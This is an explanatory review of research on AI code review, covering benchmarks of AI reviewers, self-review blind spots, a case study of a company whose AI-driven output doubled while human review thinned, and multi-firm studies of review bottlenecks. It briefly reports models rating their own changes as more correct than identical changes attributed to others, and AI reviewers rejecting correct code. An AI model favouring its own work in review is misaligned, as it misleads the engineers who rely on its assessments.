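An automated reviewer can miss a real fault or raise a false alarm by reporting a fault that does not exist. Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes, 50 of them faulty, and its automated reviewer flags 70% of the faulty changes and 10% of the sound ones. The team gets 35 correct warnings and 95 false alarms.

Someone has to check whether each warning is correct. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that at the technology company Tencent, each false alarm from conventional bug-finding tools took 10 to 20 minutes to check. At that rate, the 95 false alarms would take 16 to 32 hours. If the coding agent improves and only 10 changes are faulty, the team gets 99 false alarms, which take about as long to check, and only 7 correct warnings. Engineers may well stop reading the warnings if they know that 93% are wrong.

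A stricter reviewer misses fewer faults but usually raises more false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested five models with three kinds of prompt and found trade-offs like this. The models often rejected code that met its requirements.

### The share of known faults found

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI agents as code reviewers on 1,000 past changes to 98 open-source projects. Each change contained a bug that people had confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the merge. The agents received the project as it stood at the time, with no hint that it contained a bug. The researchers counted a bug as found if it was among an agent's top five findings.

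The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs at an average cost of $2.97 and about ten minutes per change. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7%. The best agent also found 64.2% of the bugs human reviewers had missed, which is the more useful result for a team that already has human review.

However, it also reported about six findings per change, and the test did not measure how many of the others were correct. The agents' scores dropped by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from two very large private repositories at one company. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, and this difference explained about a fifth of the drop. Across all agents, 95.6% of runs opened the file containing the bug, but only 56.2% identified the bug.

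Other tests produced lower scores. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested automated reviewers on 174 known defects, all of which had originally escaped human review. The reviewers used older models, such as GPT-5.2, and the best found about a third of the defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%, although AI judges rated 78.0% of its comments as useful, a measure that doesn't account for missed defects.

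*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested reviewers on especially difficult faults. The researchers collected 90 agent-written changes to Django, a web framework, that had all passed a benchmark's original tests. Stricter tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong changes at its low effort setting and 45% at high effort. Opus and the two smaller models tested could all run the code, but none accepted fewer than 45% of the wrong changes at any setting. Across all models and settings, the reviewers rejected the change in 27 of 315 reviews of correct changes, or about 9%.

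These miss rates are probably higher than a team would see in ordinary work, since the original tests had already removed the easier faults. Some of the misses are also debatable, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the request may not have required the behavior that the stricter test checked.

### Comments and merges in public projects

Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, examined how developers responded to agents' review comments in 341 Python projects. They classed about 71% of 53,086 comments as useful, mostly because a person had marked the discussion as resolved, which a developer can do without changing any code. When developers explained why they had left a comment unresolved, the most common reasons were that the suggestion was wrong or that the code was deliberately written that way.

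*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) checked whether suggested code ended up in the project. Developers adopted 16.6% of suggestions from agents and 56.5% of those from human reviewers. Adoption is a stricter measure than whether a discussion was resolved, but it covers only comments that propose specific code.

Developers may also ignore a correct finding because it doesn't matter to them. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) had agents search 20 entire repositories for bugs, a broader task than reviewing a PR. No agent found more than 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. But a panel of AI judges, which largely agreed with a human grader, confirmed 84% of the agents' other findings as real. The agents reported more wrong calculations and comparisons, while maintainers more often fixed missing support for particular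 kinds of input.

Merge rates are harder to interpret. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared public agent-written PRs that had received comments but no formal verdict. Maintainers merged 45.20% of the 281 PRs with comments only from automated reviewers and 68.37% of the 1,176 with comments only from people. They closed 34.88% of the first group and 21.60% of the second without merging.

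Chowdhury and colleagues attribute part of the gap to irrelevant comments. They searched the comments for keywords about problems such as crashes and security holes. In 60.2% of the 98 closed PRs with only automated review, at most 30% of the comments matched. But they did not run this search on merged PRs, whose comments may have been just as irrelevant. Maintainers may also have ignored some PRs because they never wanted the change, which would explain why those PRs received no human comments and were not merged. The merge rates are therefore weak evidence that automated review caused PRs to fail.

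### How an automated review changes a human one

Yang and colleagues calculated that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs in their test. This assumes that people working with the agent would still find every bug they found without it, but an experiment with an older model suggests they might not.

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues asked 29 developers to review small programs containing planted problems, from duplicated code to logic errors. The developers reviewed some programs from scratch. For others, they received either a review by GPT-4 or a review the researchers had written, which listed every planted problem and was presented as automated.

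| | No automated review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Planted problems reported (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on by all reviewers together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

The differences in time were not statistically significant, and there was no sign that developers saved time. Even with the complete review, they had to read each comment and check it against the code. Newman and colleagues likewise found that developers who used AI for review reported no less difficulty keeping up.

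The GPT-4 reviews listed 42% of the planted problems on average, and developers who received them found few of the rest. These developers tended to comment on the lines GPT-4 had flagged, whereas developers without an automated review looked in more varied places. Those with the reviews reported more problems, but the additional ones were mostly minor. A better automated reviewer would leave fewer serious faults to find, but people might still overlook the ones it missed.

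Tufano and colleagues suggest showing developers the automated review only after they have submitted their own. This keeps the two reviews separate but does not reduce review load, because the developer still has to do a full review.

### When the writer and reviewer make the same mistakes

Two automated reviews are most useful when they miss different faults. If each misses a share m of the faults, the share that both miss is:

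missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss 30% of faults and their misses are independent, together they miss 9%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, together they miss 19.5%, and if they always miss the same faults, the second review adds nothing. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a code writer and reviewer from the same model family are likely to share blind spots because they were trained on the same data.

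In Zhong and colleagues' data, when an agent reviewed agent-written code, the same agent had written that code in 94% of the conversations. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated their own changes as more correct than identical changes attributed to other models.

A model can still find many of its own mistakes when asked to look for them. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 pieces of their own code with proven security flaws and recognized 70 as vulnerable. All the code was vulnerable, so the test did not measure how often the models would raise false alarms.

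Using a different model as the reviewer can help, depending on the model. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) solve 116 programming problems. A reviewer then read each solution and returned a final version without running the code.

| Writer | Solved without review | Solved after Claude's review | Solved after Codex's review |
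|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Codex improved its own solutions, so review can help even when the same model writes and reviews the code. But when Codex reviewed Claude's solutions, it repaired 3 and broke 13. The reviewer's skill seems to have mattered more than whether it was a different model from the one that wrote the code. In ordinary review, an engineer could have rejected the bad revisions.

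In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested whether a different model or a fresh context helped reviewers find 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Using a fresh context, where the reviewer does not see the conversation that produced the work, made no significant difference. One review by the model that produced the work and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer.

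Yang and colleagues compared models of more similar ability. A single review by GPT-5.6 Sol found 57.3% of the bugs in the open-source projects. Combining three of its reviews raised this to 60.8%, and combining reviews from three different models raised it to 59.8%. Both combinations cost more than three times as much as a single review. Mixing models may have done no better because different models miss many of the same bugs. In Paina and colleagues' search, another model had an 87% chance of finding a bug that GPT-5.6 Luna found in all nine runs, but a 5% chance of finding one that Luna never found. Some bugs are hard for every model, so this overlap does not prove that shared training is the cause.

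Running the code gives evidence that does not depend on any model's opinion. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents, including some assigned to challenge the finding, agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL contained a security flaw. A single test showed that the flaw did not exist. Yet the reviewers in Yang and colleagues' study spent only 8% of their steps running code. In one project, Claude Opus 5 ran the program on archived web pages and found a bug that other models had missed.

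Tests can share the writer's mistakes too. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) found AI-written tests no weaker than human-written ones on four measures, but a well-written test can still check for the wrong behavior. *The Specification as Quality Gate* therefore stresses the need to state what the code should do without deriving it from the code. If the engineer writes "only gift cards are exempt" before the agent starts, the reviewer can buy a mug, see that the shop charges no tax and report the fault, even if the reviewer is the same model that wrote the code.

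## One company measured for 28 months as its output doubled

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged PRs per engineer per month. The officer and colleagues obtained the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 PRs and begin before most of these developers used AI. By the end of that period, about 90% of new PRs carried the company's label for AI-written changes.

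### The company and its records

The company sells an online customer-support platform to businesses, and the researchers agreed not to name it. Its several hundred engineers could use commercial AI tools without a spending limit. Average monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

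He and colleagues combined the company's GitHub history, which showed who opened, reviewed and merged each PR, with usage logs that showed which developers used Cursor or Claude Code each month. Bots accounted for about 38% of the review entries, so the researchers separated those entries from human reviews.

### Comparing developers before and after they started using AI

The early AI users had opened far more PRs than their colleagues even before they had the tools, so comparing users with non-users would have been misleading. Comparing the whole company before and after the email would have mixed the effect of AI with everything else that changed in those months.

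The researchers instead used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Suppose Maria opened 20 PRs a month before she started using AI and 30 afterward. Over the same months, colleagues whose AI use did not change went from 20 to 24, a 20% increase. If Maria's output would also have grown by 20% without AI, she would have reached 24, so the estimated effect of AI is the increase from 24 to 30, or 25%.

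That "if" is the parallel trends assumption. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount, on average, without the treatment. Nobody can observe what Maria would have done without AI, so researchers usually check whether the groups were moving in parallel beforehand. At this company, developers' output was flat in the months before they adopted AI and rose only afterward.

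This is reassuring, but Roth and colleagues warn that such checks often have too little statistical power to detect a difference in trends. The checks also cannot detect a cause that begins in the same month as AI use. For example, a developer might start using AI in the month she decides to take the target seriously, and open more PRs partly because she is trying harder. This is the main alternative explanation according to He and colleagues, who point out that the developers who never adopted AI faced the same target.

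The design is called staggered because developers started using AI in different months. The different start dates create another difficulty. Suppose Ben starts six months after Maria, and his output rises from 20 to 30. Over the same period, Maria's rises from 30 to 36 because she is getting better with the tools. If Maria is Ben's comparison, her 20% growth is treated as growth that would have happened without AI, even though AI caused it. Roth and colleagues use the term "forbidden" for comparisons between two people who have both already started. Newer methods avoid them by comparing each new user only with people who have not started yet.

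The estimated effect of AI on output depended heavily on the method. The simplest model estimated that adopting AI raised a developer's output by an average of 42%, and allowing for company-wide changes in each calendar month reduced this to 22%. Two of the newer methods gave 18% and 14%, and neither result was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. In *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, Hull (2026) reanalyzed 1,430 results from 116 economics papers and found that older and newer methods gave estimates with opposite signs in only 12% to 15% of comparisons. All the estimates for this company are positive, but the largest is three times the smallest, so the evidence that AI raised output is stronger than the evidence for the size of the increase.

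The comparison group was also imperfect. Of the 113 developers with no AI use in the logs, 36 had opened at least one PR with the AI label, presumably using tools the logs did not cover. When the researchers counted these developers as AI users, the estimated effect grew.

### How output doubled

The average active developer opened 21.2 PRs a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the email. Little of the increase came at the time of the email. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing as they used it more. By the researchers' conservative estimate, which adjusts for company-wide changes each month, AI use had raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026.

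Most of that gain is associated with accumulated use, and this association is weaker evidence of causation than the jump at adoption. Developers who get more done also accumulate more AI-written code, whether or not practice makes them faster. The difference between 1.46 and the full doubling comes from whatever raised output across the company in the same months, which could include better models, pressure to meet the target or easier approval. He and his colleagues tried to isolate the effect of new models but could not. In their test, an invented release date in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as some of the real releases.

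The median PR grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with 10 lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%, so engineers don't appear to have met the demand for more PRs by splitting their work into smaller ones. The average developer was active on about 15 days a month, up from 14, so extra working days explain little of the increase. But AI tools may write wordier code, so more lines are not necessarily more useful work.

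The amount of code grew faster than the number of PRs, so counting PRs understates the additional reading for reviewers. The average developer changed about 5,200 lines a month in early 2025 and 12,500 in April 2026. At the Cisco pace of 400 lines an hour, a colleague who read all of it would have needed 13 hours a month at first and 31 by the end. Some of those lines, such as those in generated files, don't need close reading.

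### Three commented reviews a month

The company's PR count grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of PRs that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Substantive reviews, those with a written human comment, fell from about 39% of PRs to 21%.

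The number of PRs tripled, so these percentages don't by themselves show that reviewers became less diligent. The table applies the percentages to a company that starts with 100 PRs in a given period and ends with 310. The counts are approximate because the published percentages are rounded and may not all start from the same months.

| Human review of the PR | Share at first | Share at the end | PRs at first | PRs at the end |
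|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval only | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100 | 310 |

The number of PRs with a written comment rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. If 10 people reviewed the original PRs and 15 reviewed the later ones, commented reviews per person rose from 3.9 to 4.3, and silent approvals per person rose from 5.0 to 9.7. In the company's records, the median reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled.

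By the same calculation, the number of PRs each person reviewed grew by a factor of about 1.6. This is less than the doubled load because that figure divides all PRs by the number of reviewers, and by the end nearly a third of PRs had no human review.

One would expect the number of commented reviews to stay constant if engineers had a fixed amount of time for close reading and approved the rest more quickly. That could be sensible, as Bartolucci and Vivo's queueing model suggests, if the changes they approved quickly were the low-risk ones. But the study didn't measure risk, so it can't show whether the three PRs that received comments were the ones that most needed them.

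Automated reviewers are another possible explanation. They posted about half of the comments in the records, so a human reviewer may often have found that a bot had already made their point. Reviewers might then approve without commenting, even if they read just as carefully as before. The company could test this by hiding automated comments on a random sample of PRs until a person had finished reviewing. If people commented on many more of those PRs than on the rest, the bots had been replacing their comments. Otherwise, lack of time would be the more likely reason.

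The constant figure may not describe the same people over time, either. The pool of reviewers grew by half, and newcomers may comment less than experienced ones. He and colleagues used medians because a few very active reviewers skewed the averages, but the averages also show silent approvals growing much faster than commented reviews.

The evidence that AI adoption caused the changes is weaker for review than for output. The researchers could compare each developer's output before and after adopting AI, but the company-wide review figures have no comparison group. Late in the period, the company also began sending some PRs through AI review and automatic approval. That policy would have reduced human review even if every engineer had had time to spare.

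### AI-written changes in the review queue

He and colleagues also compared PRs with and without the AI label from the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the June 2025 email, AI-labeled PRs took about 20% longer from the first human review to a merge, and 22% longer from the first saved edit to the end. They received about 9% more human comments but did not go through more rounds of revision.

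The researchers interpret this as reviewers engaging more with AI-written code, since faulty code should have needed more revision. The additional comments support that interpretation, but the longer delay is ambiguous because the time between first review and merge includes hours when nobody is working on the PR. An author running several agents may take longer to return to each PR, and the reviewer may be busy with other PRs.

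AI-labeled PRs were also about as likely as others to receive a human review. Human review therefore seems more likely to have become scarcer for all kinds of changes than only for AI-written ones, although unlabeled PRs were rare by the end.

These comparisons depend on a label that the company applied by its own rules. Engineers may have given AI the safer tasks, or the more complicated ones, and adjusting for size removes only part of such a difference. The automatic approvals late in the period probably shortened the measured delay, because they let some AI-written changes skip the wait for a person.

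Delays across the company fell in early 2026 because fewer PRs went through substantive human review, not because reviewers had caught up. The 90th-percentile time from start to finish for all merged PRs rose to about 66 hours during 2025 before falling. Among PRs with substantive human review, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase. Substantive review covered as many as 48% of merged PRs in one month before the email, and about 21% by the end of the period.

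### Reverts and follow-up fixes

The company merged about the same share of PRs throughout, and its revert rate stayed flat. If the thinner review had let through many changes that immediately broke the product, engineers would probably have reverted a larger share of merged PRs. The flat rate is therefore fairly good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

It is much weaker evidence that review had no value. Bacchelli and Bird found that few review comments at Microsoft concerned defects, so review may seldom have caught the kind of fault that leads to a revert, and reducing it would then barely change the rate. The automated reviewers may also have caught enough of these faults to replace the missing human reviews. The study cannot separate these explanations because both changes happened together.

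The revert measure also can't be used to compare AI-written changes with others, because the researchers counted PRs that were themselves reverts, not PRs that someone later reverted. Company-wide, the two counts should be similar, since each revert undoes an earlier change. But the finding that AI-labeled PRs were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts shows only that engineers seldom used AI, or the AI label, when undoing a change, not that AI-written changes lasted longer.

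As a more direct test, He and colleagues checked whether a merged PR's author opened a bug fix in the same repository within seven days. This happened after 45.5% of PRs and was 5.3 percentage points more common after AI-labeled ones. However, engineers who opened AI-labeled PRs were also 4.8 points more likely to open a PR for a new feature, which a fault in the earlier PR should not cause. They seem to have been busier in general, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Results for 14 days were similar.

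This test would probably miss a moderate rise in faults. Nearly half of all PRs are followed by a bug fix from the same author, so many of those fixes must be unrelated to the PR, and a few additional faults would be hard to detect among them. The test also leaves out fixes by colleagues and faults that surface after two weeks, such as missing sales tax that an accountant notices months later.

By April 2026, developers were each opening an estimated 2.6 times as many bug fixes as they would have without AI, compared with 2.1 times as many new features. He and colleagues treat this as a sign that the additional PRs were real work and not just routine updates. But engineers may fix more bugs because they have time for old ones or because the team is creating new ones. The data did not include the company's issue tracker, which might have shown when each bug appeared, and a third of PRs had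 titles too vague to classify.

The study did not measure defects, production incidents or maintainability. It also did not test whether engineers could still explain their systems, so understanding debt could have grown without affecting any of its figures. The researchers conclude that they found evidence against an acute quality collapse but cannot rule out other harm to quality.

### A favorable setting for AI

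This company was unusually well suited to raising output with AI. It had enthusiastic management, no limit on spending and many new projects, so He and colleagues regard their output estimates as an upper bound for the industry. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. A company with mostly old code might therefore see a smaller increase in output, and so less pressure on its reviewers.

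A company with a tighter budget, though, might have a harder time with review after the same increase in output. This one could run automated reviewers on 84% of its PRs without worrying about the cost. A company that could not would have to let more changes wait or merge more of them without human or automated review.

The number of merged PRs, the measure used in the original email, showed the doubling of output but none of the changes in review. He and his colleagues recommend that companies set targets for review coverage and depth alongside any output target. They also advise deciding in advance which changes an automated reviewer may approve alone, and tracking what people stop reading.

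## Activity records from hundreds of companies

Datasets that cover many firms are better evidence of what is typical than the records He and colleagues analyzed, though they contain less detail about any one team. One group of economists analyzed public GitHub activity, and another analyzed the internal records of several hundred firms. Both found that AI raised the amount of code far more than the amount of finished software. Code review at the firms also slowed after engineers got agents.

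### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers between 2022 and 2026 as they adopted autocomplete, then agents that work alongside them, and then background agents. The researchers used public records to measure what each developer produced, and internal records from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, to help identify when each developer began using a tool.

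Demirer and his colleagues matched each new user with a developer from the same calendar week one year earlier whose activity over the previous 12 weeks was similar. A comparison with developers who had no recorded AI use would have been misleading, because many of them were probably using AI privately. People often try a new tool when they start a burst of work, so the matched developer also had to be similarly active on the equivalent day. Anything else that raised activity on GitHub during the year could still look like an effect of AI, so they checked for this by applying the same method to coding tools that don't use AI.

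The table gives a developer's estimated output after adopting all three generations of tools, as a multiple of output without them.

| Stage | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (numbered versions published for users) | 1.3 |

Much of the shrinkage in gains happens before anyone else reviews the code. Developers produced 17 times as many lines but fewer than three times as many commits. The gain then falls from 150% for PRs to 30% for releases, but between those stages people have to test the software, fix it and decide whether it is worth releasing, as well as review it.

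The researchers highlight the difference between 180% more commits and 30% more releases, but this comparison slightly exaggerates how much the gain shrinks between commit and release. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not estimate an effect of background agents on releases because these agents cannot publish software directly. Without background agents, the gain in commits was 140%, so most of the difference remains.

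Releases are also an imperfect measure of finished work, because a project with monthly releases may keep to that schedule even if each version contains three times as many features. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article from October, gives higher figures for the same study: 500,000 developers, with gains of 240% in commits, 80% in projects and 30% in releases. These figures may come from a revision of the study, and the gains shrink from commits to releases in much the same way.

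Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people used the additional software. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, risen mildly in Google Play, and changed little on SourceForge, a site for downloading software. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of the four. Some of the new apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. In either case, faster code review alone would not bring them users.

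### Weak links in a chain of work

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a weak-link model, in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. At the review stage, for example, agents supply PRs and people supply the time to review them. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is zero, the inputs are like bicycle frames and wheels, and a factory with too few wheels gains nothing from more frames. When it is very high, either input can replace the other. The researchers estimated an elasticity of 0.25, much closer to zero than to the high end.

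With that elasticity, and with equal weight on both inputs for simplicity, the standard formula is:

output = (½ × drafts⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If drafts and human effort both start at 1, output is also 1. Doubling the drafts raises output by 21%, multiplying them by ten raises it by 26%, and an unlimited supply would add almost nothing more. If the output from doubling the drafts then feeds a second stage with the same formula and unchanged human effort, the final gain is only 9%.

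When the number of drafts has doubled, adding 20% more human effort at the weak link raises the gain in output from 21% to 42%. A team that saves time on writing code can therefore gain a lot by spending some of that time on review.

A simpler calculation gives a similar limit. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts writing and testing code at roughly 25% to 35% of the work of producing software. If AI eliminated that work and everything else took as long as before, a team could produce at most 33% to 54% more.

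The model fits the GitHub data, but other explanations could fit it too. When code takes little effort to produce, developers may use it for experiments they never intend to release, which would shrink the gains even if reviewers had plenty of spare time. The study also leaves out most software that companies build for their own use or sell to other businesses, where formal review is more common than in hobby projects.

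### Slower review at 655 firms

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) measured review directly, using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for analyzing the work of engineering teams. The records link code on GitHub with engineers' calendars and with Jira, a program teams use to list tasks and mark them as resolved.

Like He and colleagues, Chen and Stratton used a staggered difference-in-differences design, but they compared whole firms instead of individual developers. They argue that a firm's adoption date depends largely on how long its security checks, legal approval and trials take, which should have little to do with how fast the firm would have grown anyway. Each estimate covers everyone at a firm, including engineers who rarely use AI, so it is probably lower than the effect on a regular user.

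The August 2026 version covers 718 firms up to March. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarizes a November 14 version covering 720,542 engineers at 655 firms up to August.

| Estimated change after a firm adopted agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved Jira issues | Not significant | +13.7% (borderline) |
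| Review time | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

In August, Chen and Stratton ruled out an increase in finished work of more than 12%, but the November estimate is above that limit. Better agents, or more practice with them, may have allowed firms to finish more of the additional work by the summer. The later version also has 63 fewer firms, which may have contributed to the difference. In both versions, finished work grew much less than code.

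Chen and Stratton found no evidence that teams were resolving larger issues with the help of agents, a change that a simple count of issues would miss. They used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, then checked whether the average had changed.

The November version reports waiting time and review time separately. PRs waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the review itself took 58.5% longer. Both figures include non-working hours.

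Firms also moved engineers toward review. Chen and Stratton estimate that review labor rose by 43.4% while coding labor fell by 22.7%. The August version found no significant change in employment, so most of the added review time probably came from existing staff. If the labor and PR estimates are comparable, review labor per PR rose by only about 6%, far less than the delay did.

Woodruff had written that most teams respond to a large increase in code by rubber-stamping it, but he withdrew the claim after reading the study. Woodruff now thinks the typical firm reviews code more carefully, because comments increased and bug reports per developer did not change significantly. That may be too favorable, because a few long discussions can raise the average number of comments even while approvals without comments become more common, as happened at the company studied by He et al.

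AI tools may also have written some of the additional comments. Pipeline Mag reports from the August version that AI tools wrote 23.3% of review comments. If the 35% increase includes those comments, the number written by people rose by only about 4% per PR. The bug reports are reassuring, but the study has no data on production incidents, and Woodruff points out that companies that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most.

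### Too much to read, or worse drafts

In Chen and Stratton's model, agents can cause a review bottleneck by increasing the amount of code or by lowering its quality. Firms need more reviewers or quicker ways to check code if the problem is the amount, but if the code is worse, faster reviewers would still have to send much of it back.

Pipeline Mag argues that draft quality is the main cause, citing a near doubling of "changes requested per pull request" while PR size stayed flat. That figure is actually the share of PRs in which a reviewer requested changes, which rose 12 percentage points from 13%, so a PR with ten requested corrections counts the same as a PR with one. The paper's abstract also describes a larger share of code updates requiring revisions.

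The increase still matters. Suppose a firm had 100 PRs before it adopted agents and 123 afterward, in line with the August estimate. Reviewers would request changes to 13 of the original 100 and about 31 of the later 123. The number accepted without changes would rise from 87 to about 92, an increase of only 6%, while the total number of PRs would rise by 23%.

Flat PR size does little to rule out the amount of code as a cause of longer waits, because reviewers who get more PRs of the same size still have more to read. By the queueing formula for random arrivals, if a reviewer who is busy 60% of the time gets 35.7% more PRs, they will be busy 81% of the time and each PR will wait almost three times as long. A 60% increase in waiting time would therefore be unsurprising if the firm had added no reviewers.

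But review labor grew slightly faster than the number of PRs. This extra labor should have kept waiting times from growing if any engineer could review any change and each change took as long to review as before. However, 82.8% of reviews came from people who already knew the code. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that only one senior colleague could approve changes on their project, and looked at the junior engineer's work about once a week. More reviewers elsewhere in the firm would not have shortened that wait.

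Overload cannot easily explain why reviewers requested changes to a larger share of PRs, because reviewers who are short of time should find fewer problems. AI review tools appeared on only 10.8% of PRs, so they can't account for the whole 12-percentage-point increase even if they requested changes every time. Worse drafts or stricter reviewers are more likely explanations.

Even if agents write good code, drafts can get worse when engineers submit changes without reading them, because reviewers then have to catch the kind of faults that authors at Cisco fixed themselves. Chen and Stratton suggest that if quality is the cause, relief would require improvements in the technology itself. Requiring authors to check agents' work before submitting it might also help, although it would use up some of the time they had saved.

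Reviewers may also have become stricter. The same junior engineer said the company had begun requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after such code caused outages. This rule sends more changes to a few busy people, who may demand more than the previous reviewers. Review would then slow and requests for changes would rise, even if the drafts stayed the same.

This account comes from one of 21 interviews, so it provides little evidence of how common such rules are. It also doesn't fully separate the effect of the rule from the effect of draft quality, because the company introduced the rule in response to bad code. If a company without such a rule saw the same increase, stricter review would be a less plausible explanation.

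Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-labeled PRs received more comments than other PRs but went through no more rounds of revision, which suggests their drafts were not much worse. In public repositories, *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that Claude Code's changes had more quality problems and waited longer for a first review, but they were also about eight times the median size of the other groups' changes.

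A firm could test draft quality by saving the first version of each PR and asking experienced engineers to judge a random sample, without telling them when or how each was written. If they found more faults in first drafts written after the firm adopted agents, the drafts had become worse. If they found about the same number, stricter standards would better explain the additional requests. Firms could check the effect of approval rules separately by comparing similar changes made shortly before and after a rule took effect.

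Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. According to Woodruff, software output would rise by 57.8% by 2031 and then level off if review continued at its current pace, but would rise by 341.4% if review sped up as much as coding. These figures depend on the model and on five years of assumed progress, so they are weak forecasts, but they do give managers a strong reason to shorten review. Woodruff warns that the time to approval falls whether a company makes changes easier to understand or approves more of them automatically.

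### Why vendors' figures look worse

Companies that sell engineering software publish much more alarming numbers. Faros AI and LinearB sell tools that measure how teams develop software, and a report that AI has created a bottleneck gives customers a reason to buy those tools. Jellyfish has a similar interest, but its agreement with Chen and Stratton allowed it to review their paper only to protect proprietary information.

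A preliminary version of the economists' study covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. In a post about it, Jellyfish wrote that PRs were "moving through pipelines faster", based on its own data and conversations with customers, but later versions of the study found that review took about 50% longer after firms adopted agents. Jellyfish may have been describing a period when most engineers used AI assistants, which generated few additional PRs.

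Faros AI's 2025 data cover more than 10,000 developers on 1,255 teams. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* gives the main results for teams with high AI adoption:

| Measure | Difference with high AI adoption |
|---|---|
| Completed tasks | +21% |
| Merged pull requests | +98% |
| Average pull request size | +154% |
| Review time | +91% |
| Bugs | +9% |

Together, these figures are less alarming than the increase in review time alone. If they all cover the same teams and periods, bugs fell by about 45% per merged PR and about 10% per completed task. Review time rose by less than PR size, so reviewers spent about 25% less time on each line. The volume of merged code grew to about five times its earlier level, which could explain slower review even if code quality had not changed.

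PR size is probably one of the main reasons these results differ from Chen and Stratton's. PRs in the Faros data were more than two and a half times as large with high AI adoption, while PR size in the Jellyfish data did not change significantly. The method of comparison matters too. Teams that use AI heavily may, for example, work on newer products with more code to write, and that difference would look like an effect of AI in a simple comparison of high and low adoption. Chen and Stratton instead compared changes over time.

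NetForemost's *The bottleneck didn't disappear. It just changed its address* (2026) cites later, worse figures from Faros, with increases of 441% in median review time and 861% in code churn (how much code teams rewrite or delete). Agents had become more common by then, so some of the growth may be real. But a percentage increase can be enormous when the starting value is small. If the median wait for a PR's approval was once 10 minutes and is now 54, it has risen by about 440%. If the average wait was 10 hours because a few PRs waited for days, another 44 minutes would raise it by only 7%.

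A larger sample does not solve these problems. LinearB's 2026 report covers 8.1 million PRs from 4,800 organizations, according to Hyrax's *CI throughput up 59%, main-branch success at 70.8%* (2026). With that many PRs, a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still have a cause other than AI.

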